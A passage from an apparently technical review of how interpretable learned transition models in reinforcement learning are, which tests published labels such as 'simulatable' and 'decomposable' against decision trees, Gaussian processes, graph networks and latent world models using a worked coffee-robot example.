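For transition models made of equations, least-squares regression gives clear answers to the first two questions. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, review this method alongside neural networks. If the matrix M holds the recorded states and actions and X⁺ holds the states that followed, the best coefficients are:

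Θ = X⁺Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹

A computer can calculate the answer directly, so nothing has to converge. The answer is unique as long as MMᵀ has an inverse, which means no input in the data is a weighted sum of the others. The same formula works with terms such as sin θ, because the equation is still linear in its coefficients.

An evaluator can check this condition in a learned model. Zolman and colleagues' cart-and-pole equation fails it because its three terms for the push overlap. A ridge penalty makes the solution unique again, but the penalty, not the data, then determines how the effect is divided among those terms. The formula also applies only to individual fits, so it does not guarantee that SINDy deletes the right terms between them.

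Researchers can also calculate how far the coefficients may be from their true values after a given number of samples. An engineer can treat the remaining error as a disturbance and design a controller that stays stable despite it. Schoellig and colleagues cite a result that the number of samples needed for these guarantees can grow exponentially with the size of the system, even if the system really is linear.

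A neural network usually has no such formula. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them in the direction that reduces the error. The resulting weights are never unique, because swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, changes no predictions. This is harmless by itself, but two training runs can also produce networks that agree on the data and make different predictions elsewhere, which is a more serious problem.

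Engineers can train several networks and use the disagreement between their predictions to estimate where a network's predictions are uncertain. Schoellig and colleagues include this method, known as a deep ensemble, among several for estimating uncertainty, but say that reliable estimates remain difficult to get for neural networks. The networks may all make the same error, which comparing them would not reveal.

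Gaussian processes offer a compromise. They can fit many shapes of curve, and a formula gives the uncertainty of each prediction. But the usual method takes about eight times as long when the amount of data doubles, and the uncertainty is reliable only if the engineer has made suitable assumptions about the noise and how smoothly the output varies.

### Recent proofs about neural networks

Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody could guarantee in advance that deep learning would work on a new problem. Researchers have since proved more about training. *Gradient Flow Convergence Guarantee for General Neural Network Architectures* (2025) presents a proof that the error on the training data almost always falls exponentially. The proof covers a broad range of networks, but it applies to an idealised form of training in which the weights change continuously, whereas in actual training they change in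 separate steps.

*Global Convergence in Neural ODEs* (2025) analyses training in separate steps for networks that describe a continuous rate of change and so are a natural choice for physical systems. Under the paper's conditions, each step reduces the bound on the training error by a fixed fraction. If that fraction is 1%, the error after 1,000 steps is less than 1/20,000 of its initial value.

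A network can reach a low training error without learning the dynamics. *Gradient Flow Convergence Guarantee for General Neural Network Architectures* illustrates its result with a network trained on random data, where the error falls as predicted even though there is no pattern to learn. A coffee robot's network could likewise memorise every past delivery and predict the next one badly.

Wang and Tyagi (2026), in *Learning switched non-linear dynamical systems from a single trajectory*, studied systems that switch at random between several kinds of behaviour. They bounded the prediction error on new data for the model that best fits one recorded sequence. For each kind of behaviour, the effective amount of data is the length of the sequence multiplied by how often that behaviour occurs. If a robot's floor is slippery on 1% of steps, a record of 10,000 steps counts as only 100 steps for learning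 how it moves on a slippery floor. The bound does not show that training a neural network will find the best-fitting model.

*Learning Ergodic Dynamical Systems from a Finite Trajectory* (2026) also gives error bounds for learning from a single sequence, and weights errors by how often the system visits each state in the long run. This weighting is reasonable for a system that runs by itself, but in reinforcement learning a planner may use the model to find a new policy, which then takes the agent to states that used to be rare. The average error over the old states is a poor guide to the model's accuracy in the new ones. KWIK avoids this problem because its guarantee holds for any sequence of inputs.

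Two recent methods are closer to control, but they need extra knowledge. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) deals with data recorded while a controller was running. Such data can bias ordinary methods because the controller reacts to measurement errors. The method produces only models that the same controller would keep stable, and it can bound their expected prediction error given some prior knowledge.

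*Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning* (2026) studies networks that keep learning while the system they model runs. Its analysis assumes that the system's states stay within limits and that the engineer already knows how control inputs affect the system. The network learns only how the system moves without those inputs. The second assumption usually fails in reinforcement learning, because the agent must also learn the effects of its actions.

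Other work studies simpler training problems or avoids learning the dynamics altogether. Urbani (2026), in *Theory of learning of high-dimensional controlled non-linear dynamical systems (I)*, calculated how training proceeds for a class of models designed for this purpose, in the limit of very many dimensions. *Universal Learning of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) describes a method that predicts future observations directly from past ones and is guaranteed to do about as well as the best predictor of a certain linear kind. Its learning procedure is well understood, but because it never estimates the system's states or the rules by which they change, a person cannot read those rules to find out what an action does.

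These results show that Lipton's statement is now too broad, but they do not justify calling neural transition models algorithmically transparent in general. None of them covers a large network that learns a latent state from images while a changing policy collects the data. An evaluator who relies on one of the proofs should say whether it concerns training error or predictions on new data, and check whether the agent meets the proof's assumptions.

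### Whether to judge the learning procedure at all

Glanois and colleagues consider algorithmic transparency important but less so than simulatability and decomposability, because their survey is about how well people can understand trained models. This makes sense for a model that will not change. An engineer can read the coffee robot's final trees without knowing how the agent grew them. The engineer can also test the trees on 185 new deliveries and, by Hoeffding's inequality, estimate their error rate to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The estimate is equally good however the trees were produced.

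The argument is weaker for an agent that keeps learning after deployment, because the model the engineer tested may no longer be in use. If the coffee robot relearns its trees every night with a 5% chance of failure each time, it may use a faulty model on about 18 days a year. For 95% confidence in every leaf on every night of the year, the agent has to divide the allowed 5% chance of failure among 192 × 365 cases, which raises the requirement from 448 samples per leaf to 743. An engineer can calculate this before the robot starts work, but only with a guarantee about the learner.

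Even then, the guarantee holds only if the office stays the same, because the KWIK framework assumes a fixed true function. Suppose a new carpet lowers the chance of a successful delivery from 0.9 to 0.7. If the agent has 448 old deliveries in its log and keeps averaging over all of them, it needs about 448 new ones before its estimate falls to 0.8. A KWIK learner that stops updating a leaf after 448 samples would keep its old estimate indefinitely. The evaluator therefore has to check whether and how quickly the agent discards old data.

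The designer could instead have the robot test each new model and keep the old one if the new one does worse. This provides some protection even for a neural network whose training nobody fully understands. But the test needs enough new data, and one day's work may include no deliveries in the rain. A model could pass a check on average error even though it has become worse for those deliveries. A guarantee for each leaf would cover them if the agent waits until it has enough samples from rainy days.

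## How published transition models have been labelled

An evaluator can apply the same tests to labels that researchers have already published. The survey by Glanois and colleagues is a convenient source, because one of its tables gives a single label to each of 18 kinds of transition model. The 2021 preprint and the 2024 journal article have the same rows and labels:

| Type | Models | Label |
|---|---|---|
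| Probabilistic | Decision trees | Simulatable |
| Probabilistic | Noisy deictic rules, first-order rules, relational action schemas, relational planning operators, a weighted labelled multigraph, a graphical model, a Gaussian process | Decomposable |
| Deterministic | Two object-oriented representations, a physics engine, a graph of transitions between yes/no attributes, a state-space graph | Decomposable |
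| Neural | Graph neural networks and four kinds of model that predict how objects behave | Partially decomposable |

One row is labelled simulatable, twelve decomposable and five partially decomposable. No row has a label for algorithmic transparency, because the survey is mainly about trained models. Such a label would have separated some of the rows. All the relational models have the same label, but Glanois and colleagues mention that only some methods for learning them come with guarantees.

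The labels closely follow the type of model. Guessing "partially decomposable" for every neural row and "decomposable" for every other row would get 17 of the 18 right. The survey labels reward and preference models very differently. In the journal article, 12 of those 15 rows are simulatable, and designers specified nine of the 12 models in advance instead of having the agent learn them. A designer can keep a reward rule short, but the length of a learned transition model depends on the environment and the data.

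### SPITI's decision trees

The only row labelled simulatable is for SPITI, the tree learner tested on Coffee Robot. *Learning the Structure of Factored Markov Decision Processes in Reinforcement Learning Problems* (Degris, Sigaud and Wuillemin, 2006) presented SPITI as an instance of SDYNA, a general design that adapts Dyna to factored models. At every step, the agent acts, updates its trees and plans with them.

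To decide whether to split a leaf, SPITI calculates a chi-square statistic for each variable it could test:

χ² = N(ad − bc)² / [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

For the delivery tree, N is the number of deliveries that reached the leaf. Of those where the variable was "yes", a succeeded and b failed. Of those where it was "no", c succeeded and d failed. SPITI picks the variable with the highest score and adds the branch only if that score exceeds a threshold. Degris and colleagues mostly used 7.88, which a variable with no effect would exceed by chance about once in 200 tests.

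Suppose the robot has coffee and tries to deliver it 40 times, 20 in the office and 20 at the café. It succeeds 18 times in the office and never at the café. The statistic for "the robot is in the office" is 32.7, so SPITI adds the branch. Suppose also that it rained during ten of the office attempts, and that eight of those succeeded, compared with all ten on dry days. The statistic for rain is only 2.2, so SPITI leaves rain out. With a threshold of 2, it would have added a branch for rain, even though rain has no effect on deliveries.

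A high threshold can also exclude variables that matter. If deliveries succeed 95% of the time when the robot is dry and 65% when it is wet, and the robot is wet for one delivery in six, the statistic reaches the threshold of 7.88 after about 57 deliveries, assuming the results match these percentages exactly. Until then, the tree omits wetness, so it is shorter and easier to read than a correct tree.

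Degris and colleagues compared SPITI with Dyna-Q, which stores its model as a table. Both soon found a nearly optimal policy for Coffee Robot, where SPITI's model had about 90 nodes and Dyna-Q's had 128. On the factory problem, which has 14 actions and 17 variables, SPITI's policy was nearly optimal after about 2,000 steps, but Dyna-Q's only began to improve after 4,000. SPITI's model settled at fewer than 700 nodes, while Dyna-Q's had reached about 2,500 and was still growing.

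These figures make it possible to check the label. If the engineer needs five seconds to read a node, the times for reading the whole model are:

| Problem | Trees | Nodes | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee Robot | 24 | About 90 | About 7.5 minutes |
| Factory | 238 | Fewer than 700 | Up to 58 minutes |
| Noisy problem, high threshold | 64 | Fewer than 300 | Up to 25 minutes |
| Noisy problem, low threshold | 64 | More than 9,000 | More than 12 hours |

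Within ten minutes, the engineer could read only the Coffee Robot model in full. The two models of the noisy problem differed only in the threshold. "Simulatable" therefore describes some of the models that SPITI produces, not SPITI itself.

A single prediction is much easier. The factory model has 238 trees but fewer than 700 nodes, so an average tree has about one test. The engineer would need around 17 tests and 16 multiplications to predict a complete next state, which is feasible in ten minutes. The label is therefore reasonable for the factory model only if it refers to one prediction rather than the whole model.

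The survey is also inconsistent about SPITI. In the table, Glanois and colleagues call its transition model simulatable. In the text, they cite it as an example of an agent with a simulatable reward model and "decomposable transition and decision-making models". Both the preprint and the journal article contain this discrepancy.

Both labels can be correct, because under Lipton's definitions a model can be simulatable and decomposable at once. The inputs in Coffee Robot have names, and each leaf gives the probability of an observable event. The calculation that combines the trees has a clear meaning only if the variables change independently, which Degris and colleagues assume. The survey and the comparison by Billa and colleagues give only one label per model, so readers cannot see that both labels could apply.

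### A Gaussian process with named parts

The Gaussian process in the survey's table comes from *Interpretable Dynamics Models for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Kaiser, Otte and colleagues, 2019), which uses a test problem called Wet-Chicken. A canoeist tries to get as close as possible to a waterfall without falling, and has to start again after a fall. The river is 5 units long and 5 wide. At distance y from one bank, the current carries the canoe 3y/5 units downstream per step, and turbulence moves it up to 3.5 − 3y/5 units in either direction.

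Near one bank, there is no current but a lot of turbulence. Near the other, the canoe drifts an average of one unit per step towards the waterfall even if the canoeist paddles back as hard as possible. The best place is somewhere in between.

Kaiser and colleagues gave the model only the assumption that the next position depends on the flow of the river, the turbulence and the possibility of falling. They did not give it these equations. The model learns each of the three using Gaussian processes. It must also infer which recorded steps were falls, because nobody labelled them.

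After training, the researchers drew maps of the river showing the learned turbulence and the chance of falling when the canoeist does not paddle. Someone who knows the true equations can check these maps. At the turbulent bank, 2 units from the waterfall, a canoeist who does not paddle first drifts back half a unit. Turbulence then moves the canoe by a distance drawn uniformly from −3.5 to 3.5 units. The canoeist falls if this distance exceeds 2.5 units, which has a probability of 1/7, or about 14%. If the map showed 50% there, the person checking it would know that the part of the model that predicts falls was wrong.

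The inputs and the intermediate results therefore pass the tests for decomposability. The parameters are harder to explain. A Gaussian process predicts by combining values at representative points, and training determines both the points and the values. No single point or value corresponds to a fact about the river. Readers can understand the inner workings of the three parts only by plotting them, and each plot covers just one choice of paddling.

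By these tests, the model is partially decomposable because each part has a known role but its parameters have no plain meaning. Glanois and colleagues call neural models partially decomposable but call this one decomposable. One could defend their choice because, with only two position variables, a map shows everything the part predicts for a given action. That defence does not work for a model with 20 variables, or under Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' definition, which requires people to understand the parts without further tools.

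The row's name is also misleading, because the model's readability does not come from its Gaussian processes. Kaiser and colleagues tried an ordinary Gaussian process without the three parts. It could not represent the varying turbulence or the sudden jump after a fall, and the agent did not learn a successful policy from it. The structured model needed about 250 observations to produce a good policy, whereas the model-free method NFQ needed about 2,500. Kaiser and colleagues attribute this difference to the knowledge they built into the model.

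This knowledge has to be correct. If the river also had a whirlpool, which the model has no part for, the whirlpool's effects would end up in the parts for the flow, the turbulence or the chance of falling. The names of those parts would then no longer describe everything the parts had learned. Kaiser and colleagues suggest discussing the learned parts with experts, but report no test in which experts looked for such errors.

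### A graph of stored observations

The state-space graph in the table comes from *Search on the Replay Buffer* (2019), by Eysenbach and colleagues. As Glanois and colleagues describe it, the method turns the agent's stored observations into a graph and uses Dijkstra's algorithm to find the shortest path to a goal. A separate policy then moves the agent along the path. The method was designed for navigation with complex inputs, such as images.

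For a coffee robot with a camera, each node might be a photograph taken in the building. Suppose the graph gives distances of 5 steps from the desk to the corridor, 8 from the corridor to the café and 20 directly from the desk to the café. The algorithm chooses the route through the corridor because 5 plus 8 is 13, which is less than 20. A person can follow this calculation easily, and can check the plan by looking at the photographs in order.

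Whether the whole graph is decomposable depends on the nodes and the distances. A person can recognise a café in a photograph, even though the individual pixels mean nothing to them, but they can't see which features the method uses. If two corridors on different floors look the same, the graph may contain a short link between them, and someone checking the photographs could make the same mistake.

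The distances in the graph are meaningful if they record how many steps the robot took. If a neural network estimates them from pairs of images, the engineer can still test an estimate of eight steps from the corridor to the café by sending the robot there, but cannot see how the network calculated it. The graph would then be only partially decomposable.

The graph's size also limits how much of it the engineer can check. A graph of 1,000 photographs could have up to 999,000 one-way links, which would take almost 58 days to read at five seconds each. The engineer could check one planned route in a minute or two, but that would not rule out a bad link elsewhere.

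In the graph from the row above this one, by A. Zhang and colleagues (2018), each node is a set of yes/no attributes that users defined. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a low-level policy could take the agent from one set of attributes to another. For the coffee robot, a node might be "has coffee, in the office". Both graphs are "decomposable" in the table, although a person defined the nodes in only one of them.

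### Boosted trees in a neural row

Glanois and colleagues list the Object-Level Reinforcement Learner, by Agnew and Domingos, among the neural models, but by their own description it uses gradient-boosted decision trees to predict how objects behave. The method first divides each video frame into blobs of pixels, tracks them over time, and treats blobs that behave alike as an object.

The mistake is understandable, since Agnew and Domingos developed the method as an alternative to deep reinforcement learning and kept "deep" in the title of their 2020 paper, *Self-Supervised Object-Level Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A reader who relied on the heading would still be wrong about how the model makes its predictions.

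The label is easier to justify than the heading. Gradient boosting trains many small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. To predict how far a trolley will move, the first tree might give 3 cm, the second might add 0.4 cm and the third might subtract 0.1 cm. A leaf in the fiftieth tree corrects the sum of the previous 49, so it is hard to describe in a plain sentence. With 100 trees of three tests each, a person would have to work through 300 tests for one prediction, which would take 25 minutes at five seconds per test.

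The objects may not have obvious names either, because the method finds them without human labels. If a coffee robot always carries its cup in the same position, the two move together and might look like a single object. The model would then have no variable for "the robot has coffee". An inspector would have to watch the video to work out what each object stood for.

"Partially decomposable" is therefore a fair description of this model. Its boosted trees make sense only as a sum, whereas an engineer can read SPITI's trees separately because each predicts a different variable. Both models consist of decision trees, so the reason is not that either is neural.

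### What the labels leave out

Glanois and colleagues agree with Lipton that no family of models is simulatable at every size, but the table of transition models doesn't include the sizes of the trained models, so readers can't use it to check whether a model is simulatable. A note in another table, on relational methods, explains that "simulatable" assumes small domains, but the table of transition models has no such note.

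The survey's table labels models without specifying who should be able to understand them. The survey generally takes the view of a system designer, but a label copied from the table into another paper loses that qualification. An office manager could then easily take "decomposable" to mean that any employee can understand the model.

The labels also do not rest on tests of whether people could understand the models. Degris and colleagues measured reward, accuracy and the number of nodes, while Kaiser and colleagues measured reward and the amount of data needed. *Relevance-Guided Modeling of Object Dynamics for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared the Object-Level Reinforcement Learner with human players and found that it needed slightly less experience than they did to learn Atari games. The comparison did not test whether a person could understand the method's model of the games.

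In the journal article, Glanois and colleagues add that interpretability generally lies on a continuum, from black boxes such as deep neural networks to clearly interpretable models such as structured programs. They acknowledge that finer definitions would be useful but consider them beyond the scope of a survey. The table gives an overview of a large field, as they intended. It is weaker evidence about any particular model, because two models with the same label can be far apart on the continuum.

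### A survey organised by what people want explained

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and organises them by what each method explains and how. A method may explain the agent's whole policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. One way to explain a policy is with a "human-readable MDP", a version of the decision process that lets the user understand the agent's information, its actions and the dynamics of the environment. Most readable transition models would fit this category.

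Saulières divides this group into intrinsic methods, which build a decision process that people can understand from the start, and post-hoc methods, which transform an existing one to make it understandable. The difference matters to an evaluator because a transformed model may not match the original. The docking tree, for example, sometimes gave different outputs from the network it copied.

The two surveys classify some of the same work differently. Saulières lists the graphs by Eysenbach and colleagues and by A. Zhang and colleagues under hierarchical policies, because both help choose subgoals for a lower-level policy. He also notes that neither method was focused on explainability. Glanois and colleagues classify Boolean task algebra, a method for combining tasks, as a preference model, while Saulières lists it under hierarchical policies.

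Both classifications of the graph are defensible, because it predicts which observations the agent can reach, as a transition model does, and the agent uses it to choose where to go next. Saulières's grouping makes it easier to find methods for answering a given question, but an engineer cannot use it to determine whether every part of a model has a meaning or how long a prediction would take.

The transition model of Kaiser and colleagues directly shows how likely a canoeist is to fall. It may not be enough to explain why the canoeist paddled left, because they trained a neural network with two layers of 20 units to choose the action.

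### A form for reporting a label

A short form can record what a single label leaves out. This one describes the version of the coffee robot that uses a camera to tell whether it is wet. The designer supplied the branches of the trees, and the robot learned the probabilities.

| Item | Entry for the coffee robot |
|---|---|
| Component | Transition model: 24 decision trees, one for each action and variable |
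| Question it answers | What is likely to happen after an action |
| Definitions | Lipton's, with algorithmic transparency in the learner sense |
| Reader and limits | An engineer with the variable names, a calculator and ten minutes; answers must be within 0.01 of the model's |
| Total size | At most 192 leaves, or 16 minutes of reading |
| One prediction | Up to 18 tests and five multiplications |
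| Ten-step rollout | Up to 180 tests for one path, or 15 minutes |
| Source of the inputs | Sensors for five variables; a neural network for "the robot is wet" |
| Meaning of the parts | Every branch and leaf has a plain meaning; combining the trees assumes that the variables change independently |
| Learning procedure | Counting, with 448 samples per leaf for an error of at most 0.1 in every leaf, at 95% confidence; assumes correct branches, independent samples and an unchanging office |
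| Test with people | None |
| Simulatable? | Yes for one prediction, judging by the counts; no for the whole model or a ten-step rollout |
| Decomposable? | Yes, provided that the camera network really detects wetness |
| Algorithmically transparent? | Yes for the probabilities; the branches came from the designer |

Readers who disagree with a label can now challenge a specific entry. If an engineer needs ten seconds per test, the 18 tests for one prediction would take three minutes, leaving seven minutes for the multiplications, so that label would probably still hold. It would no longer hold if an experiment showed that most engineers multiply the probabilities incorrectly.

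The form also shows what is missing from a published paper. For SPITI's factory model, Degris and colleagues report the number of nodes, the threshold and the amount of experience. From these, an evaluator could fill in the size and estimate the work for one prediction, but would still have to choose a reader and run a test with people. The entry for the learning procedure would differ from the coffee robot's because SPITI chooses its own branches, and a guarantee about the probabilities does not cover that choice.

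If the coffee robot relearns its trees every night, the form should include the model's date. A script can recount the leaves and tests each morning. Repeating an experiment with people that often would be impractical, so the designer could set a maximum size, test people on trees of that size and have the robot reject any larger model.

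## Applying the tests to neural transition models

Glanois and colleagues call several neural transition models "partially decomposable", meaning that each model divides into parts whose roles people know, although nobody can read the calculations inside some of those parts.

### When a network earns the label

For a neural transition model to count as decomposable, a tester should be able to describe each part's role in a sentence and give a reason to believe that the part performs only that role. Having layers is not enough, because every deep network has them and nobody knows in advance what most of them will do.

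The best reason to call a neural transition model decomposable is that its connections limit which variables can affect each prediction. Suppose six small networks each predict one of the coffee robot's six variables, and the network for "the robot is wet" receives only the action and the variables for rain, the umbrella, the robot's location and whether it is already wet. Nobody can interpret that network's weights, but an engineer can be certain that the coffee variables don't affect its prediction. If all six networks shared a first layer that received every variable, each output would still have a name, but the engineer would lose that certainty.

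Other roles depend on training. A designer may hope that one part of a network will represent the cup in a camera image, but the architecture does not guarantee this. The tester has to experiment, for example by moving the cup and checking which parts of the network respond.

### A graph network for linked bodies

Sanchez-Gonzalez, Heess and colleagues (2018), in *Graph Networks as Learnable Physics Engines for Inference and Control*, modelled simulated machines such as a swimmer made of rigid links. Their network treats each body as a node in a graph and each joint as an edge. Thirteen numbers describe a body's position, orientation, speed and rotation. Other inputs give its mass, the type of each joint, gravity and the action applied at each joint, so every input has a plain meaning.

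One pass through the network has four steps:

1. For each joint, an edge network takes the two bodies, the joint and the properties of the whole system, and returns a list of numbers called a message.
2. The model adds up the messages that arrive at each body.
3. For each body, a node network takes this sum, the body's own state and the properties of the whole system, and returns a new description of the body.
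4. A global network combines all the messages and bodies into a new description of the whole system.

The same edge network handles every joint and the same node network handles every body, so the model can describe machines of different lengths. After training on swimmers with 3 to 6 and 8 to 9 links, it made very accurate predictions for swimmers with 7 and 10 links, and its predictions gradually worsened from 11 to 15 links. On six of seven simulated systems, it had a lower error than an ordinary network that received the same data as one long list.

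In the first pass, the wiring ensures that a message depends only on one joint, its two bodies and general properties such as gravity. But the second pass also receives the first pass's global description, which contains information about every body. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues added the second pass so that it could use this information, and found that it greatly improved performance. A second-pass message between two links may therefore depend on what the other end of the swimmer is doing.

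The messages also may not all be forces in the simulated machine, because some may help realign its joints. The researchers added noise to the bodies' states during training, which left the joints slightly dislocated, and the network learned to correct this.

Each message consists of 128 unnamed numbers, so nobody can read it directly. The edge network has two or three hidden layers of 256 to 512 units. Even the smallest version has 256 × 256 = 65,536 weights between two layers. At five seconds per multiplication, a person would need 91 hours to work through them for a single joint. The model is therefore partially decomposable but not simulatable.

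In another version, the masses and other fixed properties are unknown. An additional network takes 20 steps as input and summarises these properties in ten numbers for each body and joint. This version has fewer named inputs, so less of it is decomposable.

### Objects found in images

*Entity Abstraction in Visual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Veerapaneni, Co-Reyes et al., 2019) presents OP3, a model that starts from images and has to find the objects itself. OP3 describes a scene by several "entities", each a learned code that starts at random values. It turns each code into a picture of one object and a mask showing which pixels the object covers, then combines the pictures using the masks. It compares the result with the real image, adjusts the codes to reduce the difference, and repeats the process. The random start matters because identical codes would all get the same adjustments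 and end up describing the same thing.

OP3 predicts the next state by applying the same small networks to every entity. One calculates how the entity would change by itself, another how the action affects it, and a third how each other entity affects it. With five entities, the third network runs 5 × 4 = 20 times. OP3 adds up the effects of the other entities, and a final network combines everything into the entity's next code.

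Veerapaneni and colleagues trained OP3 to predict where a falling block would settle in scenes of up to five objects, then used it to plan towers of up to nine. OP3 built 82% of the towers correctly, compared with 76% for a model given the true outlines of the objects and 24% for a video prediction model without separate entities. The comparison supports dividing a model into objects, but does not show that people can understand the resulting model.

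The masks let a person see what each entity stands for, but not which numbers in its code record its colour or position. What an entity stands for can also change. In a video of a robot arm moving cloth, OP3 first grouped the towel, the arm and the dark edges of a container together, and separated them only after the arm had moved. Anyone who labelled the entities from the first image would have labelled them wrongly. The researchers judged these real videos by eye, so there is no measure of how often the separation succeeded.

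| | Graph network | OP3 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the prediction | Named physical quantities | Learned codes, with masks showing what they cover |
| Known roles | One message per joint in the first pass; one update per body | Effects of the entity itself, the action and each other entity |
| Unreadable parts | Messages and the networks that process them | Codes and the networks that process them |

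Both models can be called "partially decomposable", but the graph network passes the test for inputs, while OP3 passes it only in part. Anyone who applies the label in a report should state which parts of the model it covers.

### A latent model

DreamerV3, a later design in the Dreamer family, has no separate part for each object. It predicts latent states, which *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes as summaries of the information needed to predict the future.

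DreamerV3 fails the test for simulatability. The version that Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) tested in *world2vec* has 17 million parameters, which would take a person 2.7 years to read at five seconds each. Even if a prediction used only one parameter in a thousand, the multiplications would take almost 24 hours at that rate.

A neural transition model fails the decomposability test because its inputs are learned numerical codes that no one has named. Names worked out for one trained model might not apply to another. Schmidt and colleagues trained the same design several times and fitted linear formulas to translate one model's codes into another's. For DreamerV3, the formulas explained 43.4% of the variation on average. The codes may have more in common than this, since a linear formula can miss a complicated relationship, but a person could not simply reuse the names.

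An inspector could still look for impossible events in the images that DreamerV3 produces from its latent states, as in the strategy game, but this would not explain how the model calculates its predictions.

DreamerV3's learning procedure also fails the test of algorithmic transparency. The codes differ between runs, so training does not have a unique result, and none of the recent convergence proofs covers a model of this kind.

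### Smaller models and readable equations

World2vec, the method that Schmidt and colleagues introduce, aims for latent states that follow the real dynamics more closely. Its encoder turns three successive images into a code z. A second network, f, predicts how fast the code changes under an action a, and the model takes a small step in that direction:

next z = z + Δt × f(z, a)

Here Δt is the length of the time step. The model repeats this for 10 to 40 steps, and training compares each predicted code with the code of the image that followed. An encoder could make every prediction trivially correct by giving every image the same code, so training also favors codes that are spread out.

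Schmidt and colleagues compared world2vec with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, another latent model, on three control tasks with a maximum reward of 1,000. "Consistency" is the share of variation that a linear translation between training runs explains. The world2vec row gives the version with the higher rewards:

| Model | Parameters | Consistency | Pendulum | Reacher | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
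| DreamerV3 | 17 million | 43.4% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 5 million | 87.5% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| world2vec | About 300,000 | 95.5% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

World2vec did well on two tasks but failed to swing up the pole in CartPole from images. The conditions also differed. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from rewards while acting for up to a million steps, whereas world2vec learned without rewards from 200,000 images of random actions and received images of the goal when planning.

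A model with about 57 times fewer parameters than DreamerV3 is still far too large to work through by hand. The part that predicts changes in the code has 42,000 parameters, which would take more than 58 hours to read. High consistency means that if somebody worked out what the codes meant in one model, most of that work should carry over to another, but it does not show what the codes mean.

To make the dynamics readable, Schmidt and colleagues replaced the second network with sparse polynomial equations, as in SINDy. They tested this version on 71 chaotic systems, whose behaviour is very sensitive to their starting state. The encoder received 50 measurements that a fixed random network had computed from the true variables, not the variables themselves.

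The equations did about as well as a neural network in the same role. In the median system, a linear formula could recover about 70% of the variation in the true state from the codes when the simulation had no random disturbances, and 97% when the disturbances were strongest. The researchers had expected an improvement because disturbances make every variable vary, which gives the encoder more to learn from.

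Schmidt and colleagues show the equations for only one system, so these results do not mean that the method recovered 71 readable laws. They chose that system from the ten with the best predictions because its equations agreed most closely between training runs. They also gave the method the highest power in each system's true equations. The systems had no actions, so the equations could not predict the effect of an agent's actions. In the control tasks, the dynamics model remained a neural network.

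Even a short equation may be hard to interpret if its variables are codes. Suppose a trolley rolls at constant speed, and an encoder describes it by two numbers, z₁ = position + speed and z₂ = position − speed. The exact equations are:

rate of change of z₁ = (z₁ − z₂) / 2

rate of change of z₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / 2

A person can easily calculate both, but must know how the codes were mixed to see that they mean "the position changes at the speed of the trolley". To write their equations in familiar variables, Schmidt and colleagues fitted a translation to the true states and left out coefficients below 0.1. An engineer who does not know the true states cannot make this translation. The researchers suggest an unsupervised method by Muratore and Mathis for future work.

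### Extracting equations from a graph network

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) extracted equations from a trained graph network instead of building them into a model. The network predicted each particle's acceleration from the sum of the messages arriving at it, so the messages played the role of forces in Newton's laws.

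To extract formulas, Cranmer and colleagues first train the network with a restriction that favours short messages. They then use symbolic regression to search for one formula that reproduces the message network and another that reproduces the node network. Searching separately saves a great deal of work. If each formula has a billion candidates, a joint search has to consider 10¹⁸ pairs, while two separate searches consider two billion formulas in total. Finally, they replace the networks with the formulas and refit the formulas' constants to the data.

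To find out whether the messages represented forces, they took the message components that varied most and tried to express each as a weighted sum of the true force's components. A score of 1 means a perfect match. These are some of the scores for particles moving in two dimensions:

| Force between particles | No restriction | Two numbers per message | Penalty on large messages |
|---|---|---|---|
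| Attraction that falls with the square of distance | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

Without a restriction, the main message components had almost no linear relation to the forces, even though the messages had the same place in the calculation. This is a good reason not to infer physical meanings from a graph network's wiring. Limiting each message to two numbers gave a close match in all three cases, but the penalty failed for charges, so a tester cannot assume that a restriction that works for one force will work for another.

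The comparison also relied on knowing the forces in the simulations. The researchers later applied the method to simulated dark matter, where nobody knew the correct formula, and found a new formula that uses nearby structures to predict how concentrated the matter is. In such a case, a tester can check the formula's predictions but cannot compare the messages with a known answer.

### Labelling a readable copy

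The extracted formulas may be simulatable and decomposable without making the original network so. If the agent plans with the formulas, they are its transition model and their labels apply to it. If it still plans with the network, the formulas are a post-hoc explanation, and their usefulness depends on their fidelity, or how closely they match the network.

Cranmer and colleagues found that their formulas were more accurate than the network on data unlike the training data. This is a good reason to use the formulas instead. But it also means the formulas and the network disagree on such data, so the formulas may mislead someone who uses them to predict the network's behavior there.

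Suppose a neural transition model has learned the mistaken rule that carrying an umbrella makes the coffee robot wet. An engineer builds a small decision tree to imitate the network, but the tree leaves out the umbrella. The tree looks sensible and may predict the weather's effect more accurately than the network does, but the planner still uses the network, so it sends the robot out without its umbrella.

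Average fidelity can hide such differences. Suppose the network predicts that deliveries succeed 95% of the time when the robot is dry and 65% when it is wet, and the copy always gives 90%. If the robot is wet for one delivery in six, the average difference is:

5/6 × 0.05 + 1/6 × 0.25 = 0.083

But when the robot is wet, the difference is 0.25. The tester should therefore report the largest difference as well as the average, and compare rollouts as well as single steps.

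Fidelity is easier to measure than accuracy in the office, because a script can query the network without moving the robot. For the coffee robot, the script can compare the network and the copy on all 256 state-action pairs. With camera images, it has to sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, 18,445 independent samples are enough to estimate the share of disagreements to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

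The samples should include states that the planner will reach. Schmidt and colleagues tested LeWM, another latent model, on episodes of random actions. Its predictions one second ahead explained 95.2% of the variation in the codes that followed, but a planner using the same model earned a reward of only 21 out of 1,000. The researchers think the planner reached states that were rare in the random data, where the model predicted badly. A copy checked only on random data could fail in the same way.

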